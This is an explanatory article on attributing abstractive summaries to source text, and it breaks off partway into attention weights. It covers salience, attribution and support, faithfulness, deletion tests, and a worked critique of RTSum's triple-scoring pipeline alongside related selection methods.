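# Showing which parts of a source text drive an abstractive summary, and how far the highlights can be trusted

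## Abstractive summaries, and what it means to explain one

Automatic text summarization uses a computer program to produce a short text that keeps the most important information from a longer text, the source. The first summarization programs date from the 1950s. In *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization*, Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2024) sort summarizers by how they arrive at their wording. Extractive summarizers copy whole sentences from the source, abstractive summarizers write new ones, and hybrid summarizers extract key material and then rewrite it.

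Take an invented news item of four sentences:

1. Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge until spring and to raise parking fees.
2. Inspectors found cracks in two of the bridge's supports last month.
3. Shop owners on Mill Street fear that the closure will drag on until summer.
4. The bridge, which opened in 1931, carries 9,000 cars a day.

An extractive summarizer might return sentence 1 as it stands, parking fees and all. An abstractive one might write:

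> A cracked bridge in Harwick will stay shut until summer.

This abstractive summary is shorter and combines facts that the source keeps in separate sentences. It is also wrong, because the council voted for a closure until spring. A reader who doubts it can't find its sentence in the source and read around it, as they could with the extractive summary. The words "cracked", "stay" and "shut" occur nowhere in the item, and nothing on the page connects "summer" with the shop owners' worry. In *RTSUM*, Cho, Jang and colleagues (2023) say they built RTSum because of this missing link. The system scores pieces of the source and highlights the top ones beside the summary.

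Even as models improve, readers still need pointers from a summary back to its source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five large language models current in the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Annotators found summaries from these two models more coherent than the human ones, but rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on five-point scales for informativeness and agreement with the source. Pointers to the source are most useful when the prose is smooth, because wrong details are then hard to notice.

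### Writing one word at a time

Current abstractive summarizers are mostly neural language models, and they build a summary from left to right. At each step the model takes in the source and the prefix, meaning the summary words already written, and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary:

p(next word | source, prefix)

The program selects a word from this distribution, adds it to the prefix and repeats. (Strictly, the steps are tokens, which may be pieces of words.) The probability of a whole summary y₁ … y_T is the product of the steps:

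p(summary | source) = p(y₁ | source) × p(y₂ | source, y₁) × … × p(y_T | source, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

The summarizer therefore makes ten decisions to write the ten words of the bridge summary. A program that labels film reviews positive or negative makes one decision per review, which a single set of highlights might explain. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) lists the long sequence of decisions as one reason that explanation methods made for such classifiers are hard to apply directly to summarizers.

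The ten decisions can also rest on different evidence. "Cracked" follows only "A", so it very probably came from the source. Few words fit well after "A cracked bridge in Harwick will stay", so "shut" depends partly on that prefix as well as on the vote in sentence 1. In a real example from *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, a summarizer wrote "Khan" after "Sadiq" with little influence from the article, but needed the article to write "Cameron" after "David".

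To explain a summary, then, we must first choose whether to explain a word, a phrase or the whole text. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) handle a phrase by computing its probability given the source and the summary text before it. For the doubtful phrase at the end of the bridge summary, this is p("until summer" | source, "A cracked bridge in Harwick will stay shut").

### The usual model, datasets and yardstick

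Many experiments on explaining summaries use BART, a model trained to restore deliberately corrupted text (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019). Its encoder processes the source in both directions, and its decoder generates text from left to right. Further training on pairs of articles and summaries turns it into a summarizer.

The pairs usually come from one of two news collections. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, which pairs each of 226,711 BBC articles with its one-sentence introduction, written by a journalist. CNN/DailyMail, adapted from a question-answering dataset, pairs longer articles with summaries that average three or four sentences.

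ROUGE, the standard automatic score, measures how many words (ROUGE-1) or word pairs (ROUGE-2) a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest common sequence instead. ROUGE counts only exact matches. The faulty bridge summary scores 0.9 on ROUGE-1 against a reference that ends "until spring" and is otherwise identical, because nine of its ten words match.

Summaries in XSum are harder to trace to their source by wording than those in CNN/DailyMail. Narayan and colleagues found that about 36% of the summary words in XSum never occur in the article, compared with 17% in each half of CNN/DailyMail. They also used the reference summaries to select the best-matching source sentences. The selected sentences reached a ROUGE-2 score of 28.6 out of 100 on CNN articles, while the best single sentence reached 8.8 on XSum articles.

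### Words, sentences or single facts

A highlighting method cuts the source into units, then scores each one. The choice of unit limits what a reader can learn from the result.

Words are the most precise unit to highlight. A method that scores words could colour "summer" in sentence 3 but not the shop owners. However, scattered coloured words are hard to read as a reason. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a program that checks a claim about the Rodney King riots against a piece of evidence. The highest-scored words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", which leaves the reader to guess how they fit together. It helps to link whole phrases, such as "the most populous county in the USA" in one text and "Los Angeles County" in the other. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*,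 go further and grant that a bag of word scores is an explanation only in a very narrow sense.

Highlighted sentences are easy to read. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) argue for them in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, saying that words are ambiguous in isolation, while a sentence expresses a complete thought. But a sentence often expresses more than one. Sentence 1 of the bridge item reports both a closure and a rise in parking fees, so a reader who sees the whole sentence in yellow cannot tell which half mattered.

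Relation triples are meant to isolate single facts. A triple has a subject, a predicate and an object, so sentence 1 yields (Harwick council, voted to close, the Mill Street bridge) and (Harwick council, voted to raise, parking fees). Cho and colleagues give the example of a sentence of television news that holds two triples. One is (Hugh Laurie, joins, the cast). The other has Julia Louis-Dreyfus as its subject and describes her as president of the United States "on HBO's hit comedy". If the extraction software had dropped those last four words, the triple would have turned a comedy role into political news. How well a triple isolates a fact therefore depends on the extraction software, which may drop words that the fact needs to be true.

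Smaller units can make citations worse, even when the text is split correctly. *Attributable by Construction* (2026), which describes a system for summarizing several documents at once, cites a finding that models cite their sources less well when they have to cite single sentences. The suggested reason is that a statement often depends on several sentences together, and citing them one at a time loses the connection between them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues choose the size of the unit according to what the user needs, and mostly work with sentences.

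### Three meanings of a coloured sentence

Suppose a display colours sentence 1 when the reader clicks on "until summer". The colour might mean that the sentence is central to the article, a property called salience. A program can compute salience before any summary exists, for instance by measuring how similar each sentence is to the others. Sentence 1 would probably score highest because it names the council, the street, the bridge and the closure. RTSum's scores start from this kind of centrality.

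The colour might instead mean that the sentence changed what the model wrote. An attribution score is a number that measures this influence. It applies to one model and one output, and the scores for another summarizer could be quite different on the same article. Sentence 3 probably led the model to write "until summer", since it is the only sentence that mentions summer.

A reader checking facts will probably take the colour in yet another way, as a sign that the sentence shows the statement to be true. This relation between two texts is support, and a person can judge it without knowing how the summary was produced. Nothing in the item supports "until summer", and sentence 1 contradicts it.

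For this phrase, a salience score picks sentence 1, an attribution score picks sentence 3, and a search for support finds nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show why this difference matters in practice with the example of a model that misreads its source. Looking for support finds nothing, while looking for influence finds the passage the model misread, which someone needs to correct the mistake.

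A passage can also support an output without having influenced it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The document supports the answer, but the model may have known the answer from its training and found a matching document afterwards. The reader would see the same answer and citation either way. In an experiment on answers with citations, Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of the citations were added after the fact in this way.

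*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) points out that two research communities use "attribution" differently, one for sources that back up an output and the other for sources that caused it. The paper proposes calling the first kind "corroborative" and the second "contributive". The first corresponds to support, and the second to attribution in the narrower sense used above.

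### Faithful, plausible and factually consistent

An attribution score can itself be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In the bridge example, colouring sentence 1 for "until summer" is fairly plausible, because that sentence is about how long the bridge will be closed. But if the model wrote the phrase because of sentence 3, the colouring is unfaithful and hides where the error came from.

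Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore tests plausibility alone. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions with the highlights doesn't show whether the highlights match the model's workings either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a display that colours random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking displays, distrust the silly ones, and make better decisions as a result, even though the colouring had nothing to do with how the model worked.

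How much faithfulness matters depends on the user. Bastings and Filippova argue that a developer who wants to understand or repair a model needs faithful explanations and can accept ones that look odd. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that someone will reoffend. They doubt that any method will be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies, and they would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than classify a method as faithful or unfaithful.

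Summarization research uses "faithful" in another sense. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls a summary faithful if the source supports its content. "Factually consistent" is a clearer name for this, and it leaves "faithful" free for explanations. The paper divides failures into intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the source, and extrinsic ones, which add material the source does not contain. More than 70% of the XSum summaries it examined had at least one of the two kinds, though the systems that produced them are now long out of date. "Until summer" is an intrinsic hallucination because "summer" comes from the article but the summary attaches the wrong claim to it. A highlight on sentence 3 would then be a useful, faithful explanation of a factually inconsistent summary.

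### The deletion test

If people can't judge faithfulness by looking, they need a proxy for it. The most common proxy is to remove the highest-scored units from the source and measure how much the output changes. Suppose the model gives "summer" a probability of 0.60 after the prefix "A cracked bridge in Harwick will stay shut until". The figures below, invented like the item, show how removing one sentence changes that probability.

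| Sentence removed | Probability of "summer" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | – |
| 1 (the vote) | 0.84 | −0.24 |
| 2 (the cracks) | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 3 (the shop owners) | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 4 (the traffic) | 0.59 | 0.01 |

A drop in probability means little without a control, because almost any cut affects the model somewhat. Here, removing one sentence at random lowers the probability by about 0.08 on average. A method that ranks sentence 3 highest easily beats that control, but one that ranks sentence 2 highest does worse than chance, even though removing that sentence also lowers the probability.

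Removing sentence 1 makes "summer" more likely, presumably because "until spring" was the main alternative. A salience ranking that puts sentence 1 on top would fail the test badly, because the sentence's centrality to the article is a poor guide to where "summer" came from.

In practice, researchers average over many summaries and often remove several units together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the k highest-scored units and report the fall in the logarithm of the probability; for sentence 3 alone, that is ln(0.60 / 0.06), or about 2.3. Sun describes two measures that many studies use, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the deletion test described above, while sufficiency keeps only the highlighted text and checks whether the model still produces the output.

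An early result suggests that highlighting a few source sentences can explain a summary statement without leaving much out. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had the language model Llama-3-8B summarize CNN/DailyMail articles, and counted a sentence as relevant to a statement if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. Usually only a handful of sentences were relevant, even in long articles. But as with every deletion test, the shortened text may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and that alone can change the probability.

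## Scoring sentences, relation triples and phrases before the summary is written

RTSum computes its highlights before it writes the summary. Like other select-then-write systems, it picks content from the source and gives it to a language model to reword. It extracts relation triples from the source, scores each one for salience at three levels, passes the top three triples to the rewriting model, and colours the source by the same kinds of score. Cho and colleagues published it in 2024 as a system demonstration, a paper that presents a working tool. No step needs human-written summaries for training, which they count as an advantage because such summaries are noisy and expensive to collect.

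### Cutting the source into triples

The triples come from open information extraction, a technique that finds them in sentences without a fixed list of relations to look for. Cho and colleagues use a program called OpenIE 5, which gives each triple a confidence value, and RTSum keeps the triples with a value above 0.7. For the item about the Harwick bridge, the surviving triples might be:

- A: (Harwick council, voted to close, the Mill Street bridge until spring), from sentence 1
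- B: (Harwick council, voted to raise, parking fees), from sentence 1
- C: (Inspectors, found, cracks in two of the bridge's supports), from sentence 2
- D: (the closure, will drag on, until summer), from sentence 3
- E: (The bridge, carries, 9,000 cars a day), from sentence 4

Triple D leaves out the shop owners, so what sentence 3 reports as their fear becomes a forecast. Real extractors make this mistake. From a sentence saying that Mitt Romney will be elected president in 2008 if he wins five key states, OpenIE 5 extracts one statement that he will be elected and another that he wins the states, dropping the "if". *OpenIE6* (2020), which describes a later extractor, gives the example "She believes aliens will destroy the Earth". The extracted triple is about aliens destroying the Earth and doesn't show that this is someone's belief. Lost context of this kind made up 10% of the errors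 in a sample of 50 sentences.

A more common error is to make the subject, predicate or object too long or too short. In *Analysing Errors of Open Information Extraction Systems* (2017), Schneider, Oberhauser and colleagues had two judges sort the output of four extractors on 68 sentences. One of them, OpenIE 4.2, a predecessor of the program in RTSum, made this error in 42 of its 121 extractions. The researchers note that such boundary errors often cut off something important, like a negation. Extractions can also lose times and places. *Syntactic and Semantic-driven Learning for Open Information Extraction* (2021) describes one that keeps DePauw University and the degree it awarded but drops "in 1892".

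The triple format causes part of the problem. Since version 4, OpenIE has been able to return statements with several arguments after the predicate, according to its code page, *OpenIE standalone*, so a time or place can have its own slot. An RTSum triple has only one object slot, so qualifiers must fit inside it or be dropped. The confidence cutoff probably helps with garbled extractions, but there is no reason to expect it to catch triple D, which accurately captures half a sentence. The rewriting model can't recover anything lost at this stage because it never receives the source text.

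### The sentence score

RTSum scores each sentence by adding up its similarity to every sentence that comes after it:

sentence score(sᵢ) = Σ sim(sᵢ, sⱼ), over all j > i

Here sim is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The GTE (General Text Embeddings) model computes these embeddings. The formula assumes that important sentences resemble many others and come early in the text.

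Suppose the four sentences of the bridge item have the similarities below. They are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

| | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | Sentence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ (the vote) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| s₂ (the cracks) | – | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| s₃ (the shop owners) | – | – | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| s₄ (the traffic) | – | – | – | 0 |

The last sentence scores 0 in every document because no sentence follows it. Sentence 4 has a similarity of 0.7 to sentence 3, but this counts only towards sentence 3's score.

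Deleting sentence 3 lowers sentence 1's score to 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 and sentence 2's to 0.3, while sentence 4 stays at 0. The remaining sentences keep their order, but sentence 2's lead over sentence 4 shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3, so the other scores that RTSum adds can outweigh it more easily.

Zheng and Lapata (2019), in *Sentence Centrality Revisited for Unsupervised Summarization*, introduced the parent of this formula in an extractive summarizer called PacSum:

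centrality(sᵢ) = λ₁ × Σ eᵢⱼ (over j < i) + λ₂ × Σ eᵢⱼ (over j > i)

RTSum's version amounts to setting λ₁ to 0 and λ₂ to 1, so resemblance to earlier text has no effect on the score. Zheng and Lapata tuned both weights on 1,000 documents with reference summaries and found that the best λ₁ tended to be negative, meaning that such resemblance lowered a sentence's score.

It also leaves out a correction. In PacSum, eᵢⱼ is not the raw similarity. Zheng and Lapata first compute a threshold from the lowest and highest similarities in the document, then subtract it and set negative results to zero:

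eᵢⱼ = max(0, simᵢⱼ − [min + β × (max − min)])

They did this because their embeddings sometimes gave every pair of sentences a very high similarity, so the absolute values meant little. FAR, a later method related to PacSum, also clips similarities at a threshold, according to *Bipartite Graph Pre-training for Unsupervised Extractive Summarization with Graph Convolutional Auto-Encoders* (2023).

The correction can change the ranking. With β at 0.6, the value that worked best on New York Times articles, the threshold for the bridge item is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. Only two pairs exceed it, s₁–s₂ by 0.2 and s₃–s₄ by 0.1. Sentence 3 then scores 0.1 and moves ahead of sentence 2, which scores 0.

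Without the correction, the ranking can simply follow the order of the sentences in the article. If GTE gave nearly every pair of sentences a similarity of 0.8, each sentence would score about 0.8 times the number of sentences after it, so earlier sentences would score higher.

Position is a strong cue in news. Zheng and Lapata compared PacSum with TextRank, an older method that ignores sentence order, and with copying the first three sentences. On New York Times articles, PacSum reached a ROUGE-1 score of 41.4, against 29.7 for TextRank with the same type of embeddings and 35.5 for the first three sentences. On CNN/DailyMail, which also supplies the training text for RTSum's rewriting model, the full PacSum method scored 40.7, barely above the 40.5 for the first three sentences, while TextRank scored 30.8. A sentence may rank at the top in RTSum mainly because it comes early and is on topic.

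### The triple score and the phrase score

For the second level, RTSum joins the subject, predicate and object of each triple into one string, embeds it with GTE, and adds up its similarity to all the triples in the document:

triple score(rᵢ) = Σ sim(rᵢ, rⱼ), over all triples rⱼ

Order does not affect these scores, because several triples can come from the same sentence. As printed, the sum includes the triple's similarity to itself, which adds 1 to every score without changing the ranking.

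A sum like this does not penalise repetition. If an extractor returns the same fact in three slightly different forms, each form raises the scores of the other two, and all three could end up in the summary. In *Extract, Select and Rewrite*, Guan and Padmakumar (2023) pooled triples from several extractors and discarded about 60% of them as near copies. RTSum uses one extractor, so the problem is probably milder, but Cho and colleagues describe no step that removes near copies before selection.

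The third level uses noun and verb phrases. RTSum builds a graph in which each phrase is a node, and the weight wᵢⱼ between two phrases is the number of times they occur close together in the text. It then runs TextRank, a 2004 adaptation of the PageRank algorithm for ranking web pages:

phrase score(pᵢ) = (1 − d) + d × Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ / Σₖ wⱼₖ] × phrase score(pⱼ)

Every phrase starts with a score of 1. In each round it passes its score to its neighbours, in proportion to how often it occurs near each of them, and the program repeats this until the scores settle. The damping factor d lies between 0 and 1 and is usually 0.85.

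In a small example graph, "bridge" occurs once near each of "council", "cracks" and "cars", and those three words never occur near one another. Each of them passes its whole score to "bridge", which divides its own score equally among them. The scores settle at 1.92 for "bridge" and 0.69 for each of the others.

RTSum scores a triple by averaging the scores of its phrases. A triple containing "bridge" and "cars" would get (1.92 + 0.69) / 2 ≈ 1.31. Adding a phrase with a below-average score therefore lowers the result, a side effect that Cho and colleagues don't discuss. Qualifiers are often phrases that occur only once ("until spring", "on HBO's hit comedy"), so a triple without its qualifier can outscore the complete one.

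*Salient Information Prompting to Steer Content in Prompt-based Abstractive Summarization* (Xu, Karim and colleagues, 2024) compares TextRank with the paper's own model, which was trained to find important phrases. It measures how many of the source phrases that match the reference summary appear in each method's top 15. On CNN/DailyMail news articles, TextRank found 20.8% of them and the trained model found 33.6%. On short chat conversations the gap was small, 80.5% against 83.3%, presumably because a short chat has few phrases to choose from. RTSum works mainly with news, where TextRank did poorly.

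### Adding the three levels together

Each triple takes over the score of the sentence it came from. RTSum then adds the three levels:

total(r) = α × sentence score + triple score + β × phrase score

(This β is a weight, unrelated to PacSum's threshold.) The online tool sets α and β to 1 and keeps the three triples with the highest totals. In the table below, the sentence scores come from the worked example, and the combined triple and phrase scores are invented. The last column shows the totals after deleting sentence 3, with the triple and phrase scores held fixed.

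| Triple | Sentence score | Triple + phrase score | Total | Total without s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (close the bridge) | 1.8 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| B (raise parking fees) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| C (cracks) | 0.8 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| D (until summer) | 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 | – |
| E (9,000 cars) | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

With the full source, RTSum picks A, B and C. Without sentence 3 it picks A, B and E, so the summary would report the traffic instead of the cracks. Yet sentence 3 supplies none of the chosen triples in either case, and a display that colours the top two sentences would leave it blank. It affects the outcome only because sentence 2 resembles it. (In a real run the deletion would also change the triple and phrase scores, which gives the sentence further ways to matter.)

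Triple B, which covers the parking fees, enters the summary because it inherits the full score of 1.8 from the sentence it shares with the closure, even though triples are supposed to separate the two. On triple and phrase scores alone, the top three would be A, E and C.

The three levels have unequal influence even with equal weights, because their scores grow at different rates. CNN/DailyMail test articles average 28 sentences, according to Zheng and Lapata. If every pair of sentences in such an article had a similarity of 0.6, the first sentence would score 0.6 × 27 = 16.2 and the tenth would score 0.6 × 18 = 10.8. The triple score grows in the same way. With 40 triples, one with an average similarity of 0.7 to the rest would score about 8 points higher than one with an average of 0.5.

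The phrase score does not grow in this way. As long as every phrase has at least one neighbour, TextRank redistributes scores without changing their total, so the average stays at exactly 1 however long the document is. In the small example, the four scores add up to 4. A phrase that occurs near almost everything can score well above 1, but averaging over the phrases in a triple lowers the result. In a long article, the phrase score therefore mostly breaks ties.

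A program could prevent this by rescaling each score within the document, for instance by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Cho and colleagues mention no rescaling in their formulas or implementation notes. Unless the released code adds it, sentence order and similarity between triples almost entirely determine the result, even though the three levels have the same weight.

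Cho and colleagues also describe cascade filtering, which doesn't add the scores together. It keeps only triples from the highest-scoring sentences, then drops those with low triple scores, and finally those with low phrase scores. Each stage compares only one kind of score, so differences in scale don't matter. The order of the stages matters a great deal, however. A triple from the last sentence, which has a fixed score of 0, would almost always be dropped at the first stage, whereas triple E can still rank first in a weighted sum. The online tool uses the weighted sum.

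### Rewriting the triples and colouring the source

A rewriting model turns the three triples into sentences. By default this is a small version of BART, which Cho and colleagues trained on text from the 287,113 articles in the CNN/DailyMail training set. They sampled a couple of sentences at a time, extracted the triples, and trained BART to restore the sentences from the triples alone. Special markers show where each subject, predicate and object begins. This training should teach the model to add linking words, order the facts sensibly and remove repetition. Users can also choose a chat model such as ChatGPT, which needs only an instruction.

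This kind of training can teach a model to make things up, because it rewards the model for guessing details that are in the original sentence but missing from the triples. Cho and colleagues therefore left out any training pair in which a noun, proper noun or verb from the sentence was missing from the triples. The filter is sensible, but a pair could still pass if its triples lacked a negation, a time limit or a number, since "not", "until" and "9,000" are neither nouns nor verbs.

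The display colours sentences, triples and phrases in the source and prints each one's salience rank beside it. Users can switch each level on or off, split triples into subject, predicate and object, and choose how many units to colour. The number of coloured triples can therefore differ from the three that went into the summary.

### How far the display explains the summary

Cho and colleagues say that the display lets users identify the units that most influence the final summary, but RTSum's scores measure salience rather than influence.

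The design does support part of the claim. Where a typical abstractive summarizer reads the whole source, RTSum's rewriting model receives three triples and nothing else from the document. The list of chosen triples is thus a complete record of what the model had to work with, without any estimation. If "until summer" turns up in a summary and triple D is on the list, the error came from extraction. If D is not on the list, the rewriting model added the phrase. Few summarizers allow such a clean diagnosis. (Programs that record every rewriting step extend the same idea to longer chains.)

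But readers have to be able to see the list. The tool selects triples by their totals, and Cho and colleagues leave it unclear whether the ranks printed beside the triples come from these totals or from the triple score alone. If they come from the totals, the tool chose the triples ranked 1 to 3, but if they come from the triple score, even the triple ranked first might have been left out of the summary, for example because it came from a late sentence.

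The sentence and phrase colours are less informative about influence. A sentence can rank first and supply no chosen triple, because the extractor found nothing in it with a confidence above 0.7 or because its triples scored badly on the other levels. Conversely, sentence 3 in the example has influence but no colour. RTSum also computes every score without running the rewriting model, so after selection the model may make no more use of the first triple than of the third. Methods that remove words, phrases or sentences and measure the effect on the summary address this, but they have to run the model many times.

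The rewriting model can also add links that the triples don't contain. Given triples A and C, it might write "Harwick council voted to close the Mill Street bridge because inspectors found cracks", although neither the triples nor the source state the "because". Every noun and verb in the sentence would still have a coloured counterpart in the source, so the display would make the invented link look well supported. A chat model seems especially likely to do this, since it has learned much more about why councils close bridges than the triples contain.

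So the list of chosen triples accurately shows what the rewriting model received. The rest of the display is better read as showing what is central to the article.

### The experiment that is missing

Cho and colleagues report no experiment on whether RTSum's summaries are good or whether its highlights are faithful. They acknowledge that RTSum is slower than single-step summarizers, works only in English, and has not been thoroughly evaluated on texts such as books or research papers.

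*Facts That Matter* (Ponza, Del Corro and Weikum, 2018) describes an older system, SalIE, whose evaluation suggests how to test the selection step. SalIE also extracts facts and ranks them by centrality. It gives earlier facts a higher starting score, then groups facts by subject so that the top few don't all repeat the same thing. The researchers measured how much the top one to five facts from each of 3,956 New York Times articles overlapped with the article's human-written summary.

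With the extractor setting that produced longer facts, SalIE reached a ROUGE-1 score of 17.1 using one fact, compared with 13.9 for taking the first fact in the article. With five facts, the scores were 30.9 and 29.7, and a conventional trained summarizer scored higher than both at 34.1. Centrality helped most when the summary was very short, and taking facts in order did nearly as well when there were five.

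RTSum could be tested the same way, by comparing its top three triples with the first three in the article and with SalIE's top three. Removing one level at a time and rescaling the scores would show whether each of the three levels helps. People would then need to check the rewritten summaries against the source, because losing an "if" can change a sentence's meaning but would barely change the ROUGE score.

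Testing the highlights would require a two-stage deletion test. In the first stage, the tester deletes the top-ranked sentences, reruns the pipeline and counts how many of the three chosen triples change. As controls, the tester should also try deleting random sentences and, because the sentence score depends heavily on position, deleting the opening sentences regardless of score. Reporting separately on sentences that supplied no chosen triple would also help, because deleting them can change the chosen triples only through the scores.

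In the second stage, the tester leaves the source unchanged, removes one chosen triple from the rewriting model's input, and measures how far the log-probability of the original summary falls. If the ranks reflect each triple's influence on the summary, as readers will assume, removing the first triple should usually cause the largest fall. Shortening the input is less of a concern here than in most deletion tests, because the model was trained on triple lists of different lengths.

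### Other ways to select before writing

Guan and Padmakumar's Extract-Select-Rewrite is the method most similar to RTSum, and they did test it. It also extracts triples, selects some and has BART reword only those, but it differs in how it selects them. Guan and Padmakumar labelled a triple as worth keeping if it overlapped enough with the human-written summary, then trained a classifier to predict the label from the document and the triple. The classifier was right 88.9% of the time. Its score estimates whether a person would have included the fact, which is a better guide to what belongs in a summary than similarity to other facts. Training the classifier requires example summaries, though perhaps not many, since one trained on 1,000 social media posts did nearly as well as one trained on the full set.

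On Gigaword, a collection of single news sentences paired with headline-like summaries, Extract-Select-Rewrite scored 40.6 on ROUGE-1, and BART trained to summarize directly scored 37.3. Annotators also judged whether the source supported each summary for 100 texts. They accepted 94 summaries from Extract-Select-Rewrite, 90 from BART and 96 written by people. The difference of four summaries between the two systems is too small to prove much, but one example shows the kind of error that working from triples can prevent. Where the source had "Zairean president Mobutu", BART wrote "Tanzania's Mobutu", while Extract-Select-Rewrite kept "Zairean".

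Selection was fairly easy in this experiment because each text had only about two and a half triples on average after near copies were removed. A full news article has far more. Like RTSum, the system depends on extraction, and when the extractors found no triples, the summary was empty.

ESCA gives the user some control over the selection. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Explainable Selection to Control Abstractive Summarization*, train a model to compute a score for every ordered pair of sentences:

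qᵢⱼ = σ(informativeness + relevance + novelty + b)

Informativeness depends only on sentence i, and relevance compares the sentence with the whole document. Novelty compares it with sentence j and penalizes overlap with what the summary already covers. The constant b is learned, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A weighted sum over j then gives each sentence's centrality cᵢ. Users can set a minimum for novelty or relevance. ESCA sets the pair scores that fall below it to zero, which changes the centralities and therefore the summary.

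Unlike RTSum, ESCA gives the writing model the source text, cut to its first 400 tokens for CNN/DailyMail. The sentence scores only adjust the model's attention, the weights it puts on source words as it writes:

new weight of a word ∝ old weight × (1 + p × c)

Here c is the centrality of the word's sentence, and p is the strength of the effect, which the model computes at each step. Suppose two words each have a weight of 0.5, their sentences have centralities of 1 and 0, and p is 1. The new weights are 0.67 and 0.33. The sentence with a centrality of zero still gets a third of the attention, so a sentence with a low score in ESCA may still have shaped the summary.

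ESCA's scores influence the summary it generates, so a user can see their effect directly by changing a threshold. Wang and colleagues asked people to pick the best and worst summaries of 20 articles, and computed each rating as the share of "best" votes minus the share of "worst" votes. Setting a minimum for novelty raised the novelty rating from 0.03 to 0.10 and lowered the informativeness rating from 0.10 to 0.05. Both changes are in the intended direction, but 20 articles provide only weak evidence.

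SigExt, a system by Xu and colleagues, uses a trained model to pick the phrases most likely to appear in a human-written summary, then lists them in a large language model's prompt along with the whole source. Xu and colleagues also trained versions that pick single words or whole sentences, a rare direct comparison of units. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for summaries by Claude Instant, a 2023 model.

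| Added to the prompt | Chats (SAMSum) | News (CNN/DailyMail) | Research papers (ArXiv) | Meetings (MeetingBank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0 | 38.1 | 44.4 | 32.2 |
| Words | 41.4 | 42.0 | 42.2 | 41.9 |
| Phrases | 41.6 | 42.0 | 45.2 | 42.3 |
| Sentences | 39.1 | 40.3 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

Phrases came first or tied for first on every dataset. Words did worse than no guidance on research papers, where splitting a technical term like "neural network" makes it useless. Sentences did worse than no guidance on chats and much worse than phrases on meetings, where the important content is scattered over many sentences. These results lend some support to RTSum's choice of a unit smaller than the sentence. But Xu and colleagues did not test triples, and the best unit for steering a model may not be the best for explaining its output to a reader.

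Phrases also caused errors of the same kind as triple D. In one chat, a customer asks to pay £180 instead of £187 and the seller refuses. SigExt listed "£180" as a key phrase, and the model Mistral-7B wrote that the seller had offered the earphones at that price. Without the list, its summary mentioned no price. Mistral-7B had the whole chat as input but apparently didn't use the context of the phrase. On AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency, Mistral-7B scored lower with key phrases on all four datasets, while Claude Instant scored higher on three of them.

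By 2025 researchers could get both steps from a general-purpose model with prompts alone. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 extract the most important sentences and then write a summary from these and the full document. This was one of eight prompting strategies they tried on eight datasets. A plain request for a summary often matched or beat the elaborate strategies, especially when the prompt included two examples. GPT-5, which reasons internally before it answers, scored highest on factual consistency with the plain request.

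If strong models need no help with selection, the remaining argument for a separate selection step is that people can inspect it. Yuan and Zhang's extract-then-write prompt, ESCA and SigExt all lose most of that benefit, because the model writing the summary can draw on any part of the document it receives. Readers can see which sentences the model extracted, but not whether it relied only on those sentences.

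## Scores read from attention, gradients and relevance propagation

One way to find out what a summarizer relied on is to examine its calculations as it writes. A neural network produces each word through a long series of additions and multiplications, and a program with access to the model can record the intermediate results or trace them backwards. Researchers can do this with BART or Llama, whose weights are public, but users of a commercial chat model usually can't, because they see only its text.

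Methods of this kind score every source word separately for every summary word.

### Attention weights

Attention weights are the weights that ESCA adjusts with its sentence scores. To compute them, the model gives every source position i a value eᵢ at each step and turns these values into weights that add up to 1:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

The model then uses the weights to average the vectors (lists of numbers) stored at the source positions. If "summer" in sentence 3 has a weight of 0.4 when the model writes the last word of the bridge summary, a display can colour it at 40% strength. Obtaining the weights takes almost no extra computation, since the model already calculates them to write the summary.

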